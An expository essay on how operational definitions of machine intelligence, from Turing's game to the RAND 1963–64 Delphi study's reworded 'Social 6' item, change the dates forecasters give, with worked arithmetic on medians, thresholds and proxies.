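# How defining machine intelligence by a behavioural test changes the date forecasters give for it

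## From a vague claim to a question with a date

Forecasts of machine intelligence estimate when computers will match or exceed people in some respect. Researchers have made them since the middle of the twentieth century, usually as a year, or as a probability that something will have happened by a given year. People who follow the subject tend to care about a broad claim, such as that machines will become the most significant intelligence on Earth, but no single observation would show that this had come true. A forecaster therefore picks an observable event, such as a machine reaching a certain score in an examination, and forecasts a date for it. The broad claim is the *target claim* of the forecast, and the observable event that stands in for it is a *proxy*.

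Two people can agree on every fact and still give different dates for the target claim. Suppose that Ana and Ben both expect machines to outscore every human in written examinations by 2035, to do most office work by 2050, and to take most of the important decisions in governments and large companies by 2090. (The years are invented.) Ana thinks the most significant intelligence is the one that reasons best, so she answers 2035. Ben thinks it is the one that the course of events depends on, so he answers 2090. No discovery about computers would close this 55-year gap, because they already expect the same things of computers. A third person with the same expectations, who holds that nothing without feelings can be significant, might answer "never". In real disagreements, people differ about the machines as well as about what the claim means, and the dates alone don't show how much of the gap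 comes from each.

### Definitions that name a procedure

The usual remedy is an *operational definition*, which states the procedure or observation that settles whether a term applies. The idea comes from physics. Einstein had shown that whether two events are simultaneous depends on the observer's motion, although physicists had treated simultaneity as a property of the events themselves. Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, concluded that physicists should define concepts by what one does to measure them rather than by their supposed properties. His main example is length. To find the length of a house lot, one lays a rod along it, marks where the end falls, moves the rod up to the mark, and counts how many times this can be repeated. For Bridgman, length is that procedure: "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations."

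So anyone who changes the procedure changes the concept. A surveyor who measures a large piece of land by sighting angles assumes that light travels in straight lines, and an astronomer who estimates the distance to a remote star assumes much more. Bridgman thought that, strictly, each of these "lengths" should have its own name. Physicists use one word because nobody has detected a difference between the results where the rod and the light beam both work. Tests of machine intelligence don't always agree in this way. A program can play excellent checkers and be unable to hold a conversation, so it would pass a test based on checkers and fail one based on conversation, and forecasters will give different dates for the two tests.

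Bridgman also held that a question has meaning only if some operation would answer it, and he suspected that many social and philosophical questions would fail this requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes the view as a theory of meaning. Even B. F. Skinner, a psychologist sympathetic to measurement, wrote in *Cumulative Record* (B. F. Skinner Foundation) that one could not take Bridgman's word "synonymous" literally. A forecaster doesn't need so strong a theory, only a procedure that settles the question, even if it doesn't capture everything people mean by "intelligence".

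Psychologists had already run into this with the word "intelligence". In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Boring wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called this a narrow definition, a starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He also wished that his colleagues had chosen a more technical term, because the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader. As an example of the resulting confusion, he described the public alarm about a nation of fourteen-year-olds after US Army psychologists found that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen. Boring replied that the figure concerned only the capacity that the tests measured, which stops growing in adolescence, whereas skill and knowledge presumably accumulate throughout adult life. The journalist Walter Lippmann had given a similar warning in *The Mystery Of The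 "A" Men* (1922). He observed that people easily mistake an intelligence test for a measure like a foot rule because its results are numbers, but that length, unlike intelligence, is a quality people have learned to isolate, in soldiers and bricks alike.

Behaviourism, a movement in psychology that began about a decade before Boring's article, added a restriction on what may count as evidence. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, wanted psychology to become "a purely objective experimental branch of natural science", with the prediction and control of behaviour as its goal and no reference to consciousness. Part of his case was that psychologists who studied the mind by introspection could not agree on what the word "sensation" meant. One gave sensation four attributes, another added clearness, and a third added order. Different observers could, however, check stimuli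 and responses. Watson did not have to deny that animals are conscious, because he thought one could assume consciousness or its absence in any species without affecting the study of its behaviour.

A *behaviourist definition* of machine intelligence is based only on what a system does, not on how it does it or whether it experiences anything. Not all operational definitions are behaviourist. Someone could define the arrival of machine intelligence as the year in which the world's computers together perform more operations per second than all human brains, which specifies a measurement but no behaviour. Forecasters mostly prefer behavioural definitions because outsiders can observe behaviour without first agreeing on how minds work.

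### Turing's game and Campaigne's colleagues

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known behaviourist definition of machine intelligence in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He begins with the question "Can machines think?" and within a paragraph replaces it with a question about a three-player game. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator in another exchanges typed messages with them to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then supposes that a machine takes the man's part, and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

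Turing gave several reasons for replacing the question "Can machines think?" If "machine" and "think" are defined by their ordinary use, the question should be answered by a survey such as a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. His replacement was closely related to the original and used "relatively unambiguous words". It also separated intellectual from physical abilities. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and no more reason to penalise a machine for failing in a beauty competition than to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Typed questions can also cover almost any field of human activity, and his examples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, an addition and a chess problem. Later he called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", which is close to Bridgman's view of questions that no operation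 can answer.

He did not pretend that the two questions were the same. He conceded that one could not altogether abandon the original, because opinions would differ on whether the substitution was appropriate. He also granted that a machine might do something that deserves the name of thinking and yet is very different from what a man does. Such a machine could think for years before any machine won the game, so a date for the game may be too late as a date for thinking. (The opposite worry, about a machine that wins without thinking, has occupied philosophers ever since.)

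A forecaster also could not put a date on the game as Turing first describes it. The machine first plays against a woman, but when Turing restates the question some pages later, its opponent is a man. By Bridgman's rule, those are two different concepts. The restated question is also about whether a suitable computer could exist, not when. To put a year on it, someone has to decide how long the interrogation lasts, who conducts it, and how often the interrogator must be wrong. Turing gave these details only when he later made a prediction.

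Fourteen years later, there was still no agreement about what would count as machine intelligence. In September 1964 Howard Campaigne, a mathematician at the US National Security Agency, gave a talk on computers and intelligence at a military electronics conference, and the agency's in-house technical journal printed it. Campaigne (1964), in *Time Is*, told his audience that "we must agree in advance" on what would adequately demonstrate intelligence in a machine. He had discussed this with his colleagues and despaired of ever getting them to agree. Some of his friends would be satisfied if a machine outperformed some human being, but he noted that some people perform so badly that machines might already have met this standard. Other friends would accept only a machine that excelled all human beings, and he wondered who would then be the judge.

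These positions lead to very different forecasts. In 1964, one group of friends could have answered "it may have happened already", while the other had grounds to answer with a distant year or "never", though both were looking at the same machines. Campaigne also quoted J. Meszar, who had written in the *Bell Telephone Record* in 1953 that any mental process that automatic systems can adequately reproduce is not thinking. Anyone who adopts that rule must answer "never", because each success removes another activity from what counts as thinking. Campaigne then named programs that had since proved theorems, played checkers, composed music and solved problems in freshman calculus.

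Campaigne's own suggestions were narrower than Turing's game. Three people could play bridge by teletype with a machine in the fourth seat, and each would try to tell which of the other three players was the machine. Or a man could play a series of checkers games, alternately against a champion and a well-known program by the engineer Arthur Samuel, and then say which was which. He noted that organisers could readily stage the checkers version because the program already existed. A narrower test could take place sooner, but passing it would be weaker evidence of intelligence in general.

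### Stating a forecast so that it can be settled

Decision analysis, which uses probabilities to help people make difficult choices, has a check for questions of this sort called the *clarity test*. A question passes if someone who knew the whole future, down to every measurement and newspaper report, could answer it without asking what it means. Analysts spend much of their time converting what experts know into probabilities, which Matheson and Stael von Holstein (1978) call probability encoding in their *Probability Encoding Manual*. That effort is wasted if the expert and the analyst have different events in mind. Ronald Howard, in his 1988 paper *Decision Analysis*, wrote that the test "makes sure we know what we are talking about".

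The all-knowing person could not answer "Will machines be the most significant intelligence on Earth by 2060?" without asking what they are significant for, whether all machines count together, and how to classify a company in which people and machines decide jointly. "Will a machine become world chess champion?" is much clearer, but if the championship rules exclude machines, the answer is no, however well they play. Campaigne called the prediction that the chess champion would soon be a machine fatuous for this reason, pointing out that cyclists do not enter Olympic footraces. Asking "Will a program beat the reigning champion in a six-game match?" avoids the problem. IBM's Deep Blue did that in 1997, although no machine has ever held the title.

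*Resolution criteria* are the written rules for deciding when the event in a forecast question has happened. They name the event, the threshold, the deadline, and the person or publication that will settle the answer, which addresses Campaigne's worry about the judge. Good criteria also cover awkward cases in advance, such as whether the machine may use the internet during an examination or whether one success in ten attempts is enough. These rules make the question answerable, but they don't make it identical to the target claim, and a forecaster who tightens them may well move the question away from what people wanted to know.

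Respondents often answer with a *50% year*, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A respondent whose 50% year is 2050 sees an even chance of the event by then, but is not predicting that it will happen in 2050. She may also give it a 10% chance of happening by 2032.

Analysts usually summarise a group's answers with the *median*, the middle answer when all the answers stand in order, and the *quartile range*, the span of dates that holds the middle half. Suppose nine people answer 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040, 2050, 2060, 2090, "never" and "never". If "never" counts as later than any year, the median is the fifth answer, 2050, and the quartile range runs from the third to the seventh, 2035 to 2090. The list has no ordinary average, because "never" is not a number. An analyst who discards the two "never" answers gets a median of 2040, ten years earlier, although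 nobody has changed their mind. If five of the nine had answered "never", the median would be "never".

The quartile range measures how much respondents' answers differ, not how sure each respondent is. When respondents interpret the question differently, as Ana and Ben did, the range combines differences in interpretation with differences in what they expect to happen.

### The Delphi method

One way to collect such answers is the *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, a California institute that did much of its work for the US military, developed in the 1950s and 1960s. It replaces a committee meeting with a series of anonymous questionnaires. In a meeting, as Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, explains, a dominant personality can sway the rest, people look for the group's approval, and they hesitate to give up an opinion that they have voiced in public. She works through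 the procedure with a single question, the size of the world's population in the year 2000:

1. Each expert writes down an estimate and rates his or her own competence on the question from 1 to 4. The organisers work out the median and the quartile range.
2. The experts see these figures, revise their estimates if they wish, and give reasons. Those with low estimates pointed to birth control and rising prosperity, for example, and those with high estimates to medical advances and better agriculture.
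3. The organisers send round the new median and range with a summary of the reasons, and the experts explain which arguments they find unconvincing.
4. The experts receive the counter-arguments and the latest figures and make a final estimate. The median of these final estimates becomes the group's answer.

The procedure reliably brings answers closer together. In an early RAND exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. Their highest estimate was about 100 times the lowest at first but only about three times the lowest after five questionnaires.

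It is less clear whether the answers also get better. Brown describes a 1964 RAND experiment in which staff members answered almanac questions. The group that received feedback reached a sharper consensus than a control group without it, but its medians were no more accurate than the control group's second-round answers. However, business students who used Delphi to forecast sixteen economic series for early 1966 did better than students who discussed them freely. So although a narrow quartile range is good evidence that a panel has converged, it is rather weak evidence that the panel is right.

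In all of these exercises, the experts also knew what quantity they were estimating. The question about world population in 2000 nearly passes the clarity test without rewording. When the question is about machine intelligence, experts may give very different dates at first because they picture different events. Seeing the group's median between rounds can then move them towards a common year without revealing the mismatch. If the organisers notice it in the experts' written reasons, they can reword the question before the next round, as RAND did with a question about machine intelligence in its 1963–64 forecasting study.

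## The RAND study of 1963–64: one question in three wordings

Olaf Helmer, who helped develop the Delphi method at RAND, and T. J. Gordon, a consultant there, ran the study from about June 1963 to January 1964. They wanted to forecast the next ten to fifty years and to see how well the method worked for this. Gordon and Helmer argued in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) that governments plan that far ahead anyway, on intuition if they have nothing better, so someone should at least collect experts' intuitions systematically. They had found almost no tested techniques for doing so.

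Of the roughly 150 people approached for the study, 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND, 7 were RAND consultants and 40 had no connection with it. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. On average, 14.5 completed forms came back per panel and round, so the middle half of the answers comes from about seven people.

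### How an item went through the four rounds

Gordon and Helmer illustrate the procedure with the science panel. In the first round, they asked its members to list inventions and breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. They condensed the replies into 49 items.

In the second round, each respondent divided 100 percentage points among a series of periods, according to how likely they thought the event was to occur in each. The last two periods were 1997–2013 and everything after 2013. The organisers used these numbers to estimate each respondent's 50% year. They found a reasonable consensus on 10 of the 49 items, announced it to the panel and invited objections. They chose 17 of the other 39 items to pursue further.

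From the third round on, respondents gave a 50% year directly, and also the year by which they were 90% confident. Anyone whose 50% year was much earlier or later than most had to give a reason. In the fourth round, the organisers showed the panel the majority view on each unsettled item and a minority's reasons for disagreeing, then asked for new estimates.

They also reworded some items during the study because they suspected that panel members who gave very different dates sometimes disagreed about what the question meant rather than about the facts. Several respondents had said so in their comments.

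### The item labelled "Social 6"

The automation panel's second questionnaire listed six items under the heading "Social". The sixth was "Computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth". The other five were a social explosion caused by unemployment, laws against automation, centralised wiretapping, a society that guaranteed everyone an economic minimum, and a universal language arising from automated communication. Alongside these, a respondent might well have taken the sixth item to be about the place of computers in society. But the form did not define "significant", and someone who thought mainly about reasoning ability could have read the item differently.

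For gradual developments, the instructions also asked respondents to give the time from which the effect on society would no longer be negligible. Someone who thought of the rise of computers as gradual could therefore name an early year, when computers first made a noticeable difference, while someone who took "most significant" literally would name a later one, when computers mattered more than everything else.

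The upper quartile of the answers was "never", so roughly a quarter or more of those who replied thought the event would never become as likely as not. The science panel had considered an almost identical item, about computing machines becoming the most significant *source* of intelligence on Earth. The organisers recorded a consensus that this would not happen soon, if ever, and the item does not appear in that panel's final forecasts.

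Gordon and Helmer rewrote the item for the automation panel's third questionnaire as "Availability of a machine which comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". In the fourth, they kept this wording and added a parenthesis telling respondents to interpret "comprehend" behaviouristically, as "the ability to respond to questions printed in English", possibly with diagrams. The panel answered the two IQ wordings as follows.

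| Wording | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150 (round 3) | 1985 | 1995 | 2025 |
| The same, with "comprehend" defined by behaviour (round 4) | 1984 | 1990 | 2000 |

Over the three wordings, the upper quartile moved from "never" to 2025 and then to 2000. The answers came closer together, and the late ones moved earlier. Gordon and Helmer wrote that the figures "speak for themselves", but it is harder to establish what caused these changes, because other things besides the wording also changed between rounds.

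### What the rewording did to the question

The IQ wording changed nearly every part of the original. It asked about one machine rather than computing machines as a class, and it set a fixed score, which a machine could reach without displacing anybody, where the original made a comparison with every other intelligence on Earth. "Becoming the most significant" may also describe a process lasting decades, whereas a machine either has or has not scored above 150. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that they had sometimes made the mistake of asking for a specific date for a gradual change, and the original Social 6 looks like an example.

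The parenthesis in the fourth round was a smaller change, and it made the event easier in one respect and harder in another. Before it, a respondent who thought a machine might answer every question correctly and still comprehend nothing had grounds to answer "never" or give a very late year. The parenthesis ruled out this reading. But it also specified that the questions would be printed, in English, perhaps with diagrams, so the machine would have to take the test in roughly the same form as a person. A respondent who had imagined an operator entering the questions in a convenient code now had reason to give a later date.

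The late answers changed the most. Between the third and fourth rounds, the upper quartile moved 25 years earlier and the lower quartile only one. The early answers did not become later, as they should have if respondents had merely drifted towards the middle of the group. One explanation, though not the only one, is that the late answers had come from people who required genuine understanding and who dropped that requirement when told to.

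### What else changed between the rounds

In the fourth questionnaire, the organisers gave the panel the new behavioural definition together with an argument for an earlier date, and the median moved five years earlier. The questionnaire described the majority as expecting the IQ machine eventually, but not for at least 20 years. It then gave the minority's reason for expecting it sooner, which was that problems such as pattern recognition would have been solved by then. The last form sent to the space panel explicitly asked members to consider both the reformulated descriptions and the merits of the minority opinions. A respondent who did so could not have said afterwards how much each had contributed to their estimate.

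The answer format probably changed at the same time as the question. The automation panel spread probabilities over periods in the second round and named years in the fourth. It very likely switched in the third round, as the science and space panels did, and that was when the question changed from significance to IQ scores. The old format recorded distant dates poorly. A respondent who put 60 of the 100 points after 2013 might have been thinking of 2020 or 2300, and the organisers had to choose a year. Later surveys of AI researchers measured how far the format alone can move a date. The format is unlikely to have changed again between the third and fourth rounds, so it probably does not explain the move from 1995 to 1990.

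Panel membership also varied, as some people dropped out after the early rounds and others joined. Every respondent received the questionnaires of all six panels, and Gordon and Helmer included the answers that some volunteered to other panels' questionnaires. On a panel of about fifteen, a few substitutions can change the results a great deal. Suppose fifteen people reply and four answer "never". The twelfth answer in order, roughly the upper quartile, is then "never". If two of the four do not return the next form, and two newcomers who expect the event by 2020 replace them, the upper quartile becomes a year although nobody has changed their mind.

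Gordon and Helmer also thought that some opinions might have genuinely changed during the two-month gaps. For comparison, in June 1963 and again in January 1964, the panel on war estimated the probability of another major war, and the second estimates were lower. Since the panel's membership had changed, Gordon and Helmer looked separately at the people who had answered both times. None of them had raised their estimate for the next ten years, and the median reduction was a fifth of the original figure. The organisers attributed the fall to events in the intervening seven months.

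They report no such check for Social 6. If they had followed the same individuals through the three wordings, they could have ruled out turnover, but not the effect of the arguments. To isolate the effect of the wording, they would have had to split the panel at random and ask one half the old question and the other half the new one in the same round.

There are good grounds for treating the two rewordings differently. "Never" is a natural answer to a question about significance, at least from someone who thinks that machines can only ever be instruments, but it is a much stranger answer to a question about a test score. The science panel's doubts about the almost identical item also suggest that the late dates came from the question rather than from a few eccentric members of one panel. The change of subject therefore probably explains much of the movement from "never" to 2025, even though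 the format very likely changed at the same time. The median then shifted by only five years, which is small enough that the parenthesis, the argument about pattern recognition or a couple of new respondents could have produced it.

### How other items behaved

Two reworded items from the science panel, for which Gordon and Helmer give figures in every round, provide a comparison.

| Item | Round | Median | Quartile range | Width in years |
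|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control over heredity | 2 | 1993 | 1982–2033 | 51 |
| | 3 | 2000 | 1989–2015 | 26 |
| | 4 | 2000 | 1990–2010 | 20 |
| Personality-control drugs | 2 | 2050 | 1984–2050 | 66 |
| | 3 | 2000 | 1980–2033 | 53 |
| | 4 | 1983 | 1980–2000 | 20 |

The heredity item began as "chemical control over heredity". By the last round it covered only the feasibility, "not necessarily acceptance", of correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes. The median date moved seven years later and stayed there, although so much narrower an event might be expected to get an earlier date. Both ends of the range moved inwards, as they would if the panel members were converging on a common view.

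The drug item looks more like Social 6. It started as the popular use of personality-control drugs. The organisers then specified that the drugs were non-narcotic and socially accepted, and finally that alcohol did not count and that the purpose was to produce specific changes in personality. The median fell by 67 years in all, while the lower quartile hardly moved. In this case, the organisers' feedback in the last round included a minority's argument for a *later* date, that research on such drugs had barely begun and hostile public reactions would cause delays. The median still moved from 2000 to 1983, so that argument cannot explain the direction of the shift, and the clearer wording is a better candidate. It is more doubtful that wording explains the earlier drop, from 2050 to 2000, because the format changed at the same time. In the second round the median and the upper quartile were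 both 2050, possibly because of the way the organisers converted answers in the open-ended period after 2013 into years.

For both items, Gordon and Helmer conjectured that the sharper wording had helped to narrow the ranges, and they were even less sure that it had moved the medians.

Greater detail did not always bring agreement. The science panel's item on "man-machine symbiosis" first described people using computers to extend their intelligence directly. The organisers suspected that respondents were interpreting this in different ways, and rewrote it to specify a direct electromechanical connection between a person's brain and a computing machine. At the end of the study the science panel still had a median of 2020 and a quartile range from 1990 to "never". The automation panel, which considered the same event, had a median of 2010 and a range from 1985 to 2600. The new wording described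 the equipment but gave no test of success, such as how much the connection had to improve a person's performance. Respondents may also have disagreed about whether such a connection was possible, which rewording could not have resolved.

Feedback and repeated questioning usually narrowed the range of answers. Across the science, automation, space and weapons panels, the final quartile range of a repeated item was typically about five-eighths as wide as the original. The automation panel converged least, with a median ratio of 0.73. The range for the IQ machine narrowed much more than was usual on that panel, from 40 years to 16 in a single round, a ratio of 0.40.

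The range may have narrowed partly because the date moved closer, since people agree better about the near future. Gordon and Helmer found that the width of a quartile range was, on average, about equal to the number of years until the median date. An event with a median of 2000, then 36 years away, typically had a range from about 1988 to 2024. By this rule the IQ item should have had a range of about 31 years in the third round and 26 in the fourth. The actual range was wider than that in the third round and considerably narrower in the fourth, so the nearer date accounts for only a small part of the change.

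However, Social 6 is not a typical case of rewording. Gordon and Helmer said they could not point to a general pattern of improved consensus from rewording, and offered the item as an illustration of the effect they had hoped for. They had also dropped some questions on which opinion was widely divided, judging them relatively unimportant, and did not know whether opinions on those would have converged. The item shows that answers can change greatly when the wording changes, but not how often this happens.

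### How much ambiguity to tolerate

Gordon and Helmer later thought that many of their questions, perhaps most, had been ambiguous. They regarded some ambiguity as unavoidable, because precise questions often require legalistic language, which they feared many respondents would find repellent. This was a practical concern, since their Delphi study depended on busy people returning four long questionnaires and the panel was already losing members. They still concluded that they should have tried harder to prevent respondents from interpreting the same question in widely different ways.

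The parenthesis in Social 6 removed an old philosophical dispute from the question in about twenty words, which suggests that a modest amount of precision need not take many words. However, "availability" could still mean one machine in a laboratory or a product that anyone could buy.

The weapons panel had trouble with a similar word. Its members estimated when each weapon would be ready for operation if current policies continued, and again assuming a crash programme. In the last round they gave a single date, judging for themselves whether a crash programme would happen. This date should have fallen between the other two, but for a few weapons the median was later than the date under current policies. Gordon and Helmer allowed that respondents might have changed their minds, but thought it more likely that the respondents had tacitly assumed a decision to build the weapon in the earlier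 rounds. In the last round they were dating its actual arrival, which also required somebody to make that decision. The respondents had apparently dated a different event, which the organisers had not intended.

### RAND's experiments of 1968 and Sackman's critique

Because the forecast events were decades away, RAND used questions with known answers to test whether the Delphi procedure improved judgement. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes ten experiments from 1968, in which 14 groups of 11 to 30 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac questions. More often than not, anonymous feedback made a group's estimate more accurate, while face-to-face discussion made it less accurate. In the 1964 experiment Brown described, by contrast, feedback did not improve accuracy.

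The experiments also show how much estimates move when the wording stays the same. The average change in an answer between the first and second rounds depended on its distance from the group's median and from the truth. Feedback alone can therefore shift a respondent with an unusual opinion, and it may well explain part of the movement in Social 6. The experiments can't be used to estimate how large a part, because a student who is badly wrong about a fact in an almanac may half-remember something that helps on a second attempt, while respondents in 1964 had no known date for the IQ machine to remember.

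Dalkey gives a simple argument for using the median of a group. If the true answer is higher than the median, every answer below the median is further from the truth than the median is, and those answers make up about half of the group. The same reasoning applies if the truth is lower. So the median is always at least as accurate as half of the individual answers. This is of little use with the original Social 6, because some respondents may have been dating the arrival of clever machines and others the arrival of powerful ones. The median would still be at least as accurate as half of the answers for either event, but many of the answers in that half would have been estimates of the other event.

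In these experiments, the average error fell as groups grew and was still falling at 29 members, about twice the average number of replies that Gordon and Helmer received per panel. Two randomly chosen groups also gave more similar answers as their size increased. A second automation panel of equally qualified people, asked the same question, might therefore have produced a median noticeably different from 1990.

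Dalkey distinguished knowledge, which has strong evidence behind it, from speculation, which has almost none, and called everything in between opinion. He classed much of long-range forecasting as opinion, "and possibly worse". His experiments support using Delphi where people have partial information, but they offer much less support for using it to forecast a machine that no one had yet worked out how to build.

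Harold Sackman made the most severe criticism of Delphi in *Delphi Critique* (1975). He compared the conventional method with the standards that the American Psychological Association and other professional bodies had set for experiments and opinion questionnaires, and concluded that it fell short on many of them, including test design, item analysis, sampling of respondents, reliability and validity. He also objected that its users presented aggregated raw opinion as systematic prediction, and cited considerable evidence that the results from experts and laymen were indistinguishable in most cases.

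Social 6 illustrates some of these faults. The sample was small and changed between rounds, and the organisers altered the item while they were measuring opinion about it. If Sackman was right about experts and laymen, the dates for the IQ machine may also reflect little specialist knowledge of automation. The episode would still have some use for studying wording, since laymen too can give different dates for different events. But these problems weaken any claim that 1990 was the considered judgement of a field.

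Gordon and Helmer had anticipated some of this. They admitted that their experts' competence varied and that their questions were often unclear, but argued for comparing Delphi with the real alternatives, a committee or a single adviser, which are at least as likely to work from an ambiguous question and may leave no record of it. The argument has some force here, because the organisers kept each wording with its results, so others can see that the question changed. Gordon and Helmer also proposed further research that would treat an expert panel as a measuring instrument, with an error distribution for each respondent. On Bridgman's view, changing the instrument's procedure would also change the quantity it measures.

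### "High-IQ machines" in the year 2000

Gordon and Helmer turned the panels' dates into short descriptions of the world in 1984, 2000 and 2100. They wrote that by 2000 automation would have advanced from menial robot services "to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". The description of 2000 also includes ocean farming, general immunisation against disease and a landing on Mars.

The phrase rests on the last version of Social 6 but drops the conditions that made the item answerable. The panel had dated one machine that could respond to printed questions and score above 150, whereas the description concerns a general stage of automation and omits the instruction to interpret comprehension as behaviour. A reader told that the world will have high-IQ machines may reasonably picture machines with the abilities of a very intelligent person, including some that no IQ test examines. That picture is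 much closer to the original item about the most significant intelligence on Earth, to which many of the panel answered "never".

The description also sounds more certain than the estimates were. The median of 1990 was for the year by which the IQ machine had a 50% chance of existing. Gordon and Helmer found that the 90% year for an event was typically about 1.8 times as far away as its 50% year, which would put the panel's 90% year for the IQ machine at about 2011. They warned readers to treat all the forecasts with some reservation, as the opinions of a small group whose members were not expert in everything they were asked about. But the sentence about the year 2000 gives no probability, and a reader who saw only that sentence would not have known that the forecast was about a test.

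## Why a new definition gives a new date

Other things changed along with the wording of Social 6, so Gordon and Helmer's figures can't isolate the effect of the wording. The simple arithmetical examples below use invented numbers to show what a change of wording can do. A new wording can alter how respondents read the question, how much a machine must achieve, how the event bears on the target claim, and how many people have reason to answer "never". Psychologists have also found that people sometimes judge an event differently when only its description changes.

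### Several readings of one question

Twelve respondents agree entirely about the future of computers but read a vague question in three ways. Four think it is about solving puzzles and answer 1980, four think it is about office work and answer 2020, and four think the machine must be conscious and answer "never". The median answer is 2020, and the quartile range runs from 1980 to "never".

If the organisers now specify puzzles, all twelve answer 1980. The median moves forty years earlier and the spread disappears, although nobody has changed their mind. If the organisers specify office work instead, the spread disappears but the median stays at 2020. If they specify consciousness, all twelve answer "never". The panel agrees just as fully in each case, so the organisers can't use that agreement to work out which wording was closest to what they wanted to know.

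In general, let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the shares of respondents who adopt each reading, and let F₁(t), F₂(t) and F₃(t) be the proportions of those respondents who answer with year t or earlier. The proportion of the whole group who do so is

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + w₃F₃(t)

and the group's median is the year in which F(t) reaches one half. It therefore depends on how people read the question as well as on what they expect. When the readings lead to very different dates, a small change in the shares can move the median a long way. If seven of the twelve think of puzzles and five of consciousness, the median is 1980. If two of the seven change their reading, it is "never".

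Real respondents also disagree about machines. When every answer is a year, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is the sum of two parts, one from disagreement within each reading and one from the difference between readings. Suppose half the respondents adopt a reading with a mean date of 1990, the other half adopt one with a mean of 2030, and each half has a standard deviation of 10 years. The variance within readings is 10², or 100. Each mean is 20 years from the overall mean of 2010, which adds 20², or 400. The total variance is 500, so the standard deviation is about 22 years. Clarifying the question would reduce it to 10 years, which would reflect real disagreement about machines.

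### A lower or higher threshold

A question can be perfectly clear before and after a revision and still demand less of the machine. Assume that some measure of capability doubles every d months. If it stands at H₀ today, it reaches a level H after d × log₂(H/H₀) months, because log₂(H/H₀) is the number of doublings it takes to get there. Lowering the requirement from H₁ to H₂ therefore brings the date forward by

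d × log₂(H₁/H₂) months.

For instance, if the longest report that a machine can write without a serious error doubles in length every six months, reducing the requirement from 400 pages to 50 moves the date 18 months earlier, because dividing the length by eight removes three doublings. If the length doubles only every four years, the same change moves the date 12 years earlier. The size of the shift doesn't depend on today's level, H₀, so two forecasters who disagree about how good current machines are should still agree on how far the date moves if they agree on the doubling time.

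An easier requirement also narrows the range of dates. A forecaster who thinks the doubling time is between 6 and 12 months will expect machines to reach a level that is ten doublings away in 5 to 10 years, and one that is four doublings away in 2 to 4 years. Her range shrinks from five years to two, but she knows no more about machines than before. In this model, the width of the range is proportional to how far away the date is, which is roughly what Gordon and Helmer observed across their panels.

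This assumes that capability doubles at a steady rate. If it rises by a fixed amount r each year, the date moves by (H₁ − H₂)/r years. If it levels off between H₂ and H₁, the new definition replaces "never" with a date. If machines already exceed H₂, the answer becomes "it has happened", as it was for the friends of Campaigne who required only that a machine outperform some human being.

### When the proxy must come before or after the target

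Halving the page count in a forecasting question doesn't change what the question measures. But most proxies for machine intelligence measure something different from the target claim, so the proxy's date limits the target's date only if one event logically requires the other.

If the target claim is "machines can do every job in a hospital" and the proxy is "machines can do a radiologist's job", the target cannot be true unless the proxy is. For any given year, the proxy is therefore at least as probable as the target, so it reaches 50% probability at least as early. To be consistent, a forecaster who gives 2030 for the radiologist's job must give 2030 or later for the whole hospital, possibly much later, and possibly "never".

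If meeting the proxy entails meeting the target, the proxy's date is instead the latest possible date for the target. A machine that can do every job in a hospital can do a radiologist's job, so someone who wanted a date for radiology but asked about whole hospitals would get one that is, if anything, too late.

If neither event entails the other, the date of one puts no limit on the date of the other. This seems to apply to the IQ machine in the RAND study. A machine could score above 150 and have no influence on anything, and computers could come to direct the world's affairs without any of them being able to take an IQ test printed in English. Treating the panel's 1990 as the earliest reasonable date for the original claim requires assuming that computers capable of running the world could also manage an IQ test. That assumption is plausible, but it is a prediction about computers and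 doesn't follow from the definitions.

A proxy that doesn't entail the target may still be good evidence for it, but the forecaster then has to say how good. Ana gives the proxy a 50% chance by 2030. If it happens, she gives the target a 60% chance by 2040, and otherwise 10%. Her overall probability for the target by 2040 is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 35%. Ben gives the same probabilities, except that he gives the target only a 20% chance if the proxy happens, so his total is 15%. Their answers would be identical in a survey about the proxy alone.

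### Lists of requirements

Some definitions list several criteria, and a machine must meet all of them. If three independent criteria each have a 50% chance of being met by 2030, the chance that all three are met by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. For the combined chance to reach 50%, the chance for each criterion must reach about 79%, the cube root of one half. If each chance rises from 50% in 2030 to 80% in 2045, the combined chance reaches 51% in 2045, about fifteen years after each criterion alone reached 50%. If the definition required at least one of the three, the chance by 2030 would be 87.5%.

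Criteria for machine intelligence are unlikely to be independent, since one advance might satisfy several at once. In the extreme case, a single breakthrough satisfies all three, and the combined chance is 50%, the same as for each alone. Forecasters who multiply the probabilities as if the criteria were independent will then give too late a date. But adding a criterion can never make the event more probable, however strongly the criteria depend on one another.

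People often break this rule. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, found that lay people and experts systematically judged a combination of events more probable than one of its parts, and their examples included political forecasts. This happened both when separate groups judged the two probabilities and when the same people judged both. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that participants very commonly made the corresponding mistake with alternatives, rating "A or B" as less likely than A alone. Participants seemed to have averaged the likelihoods of A and B, and had not misread "or" as "but not both".

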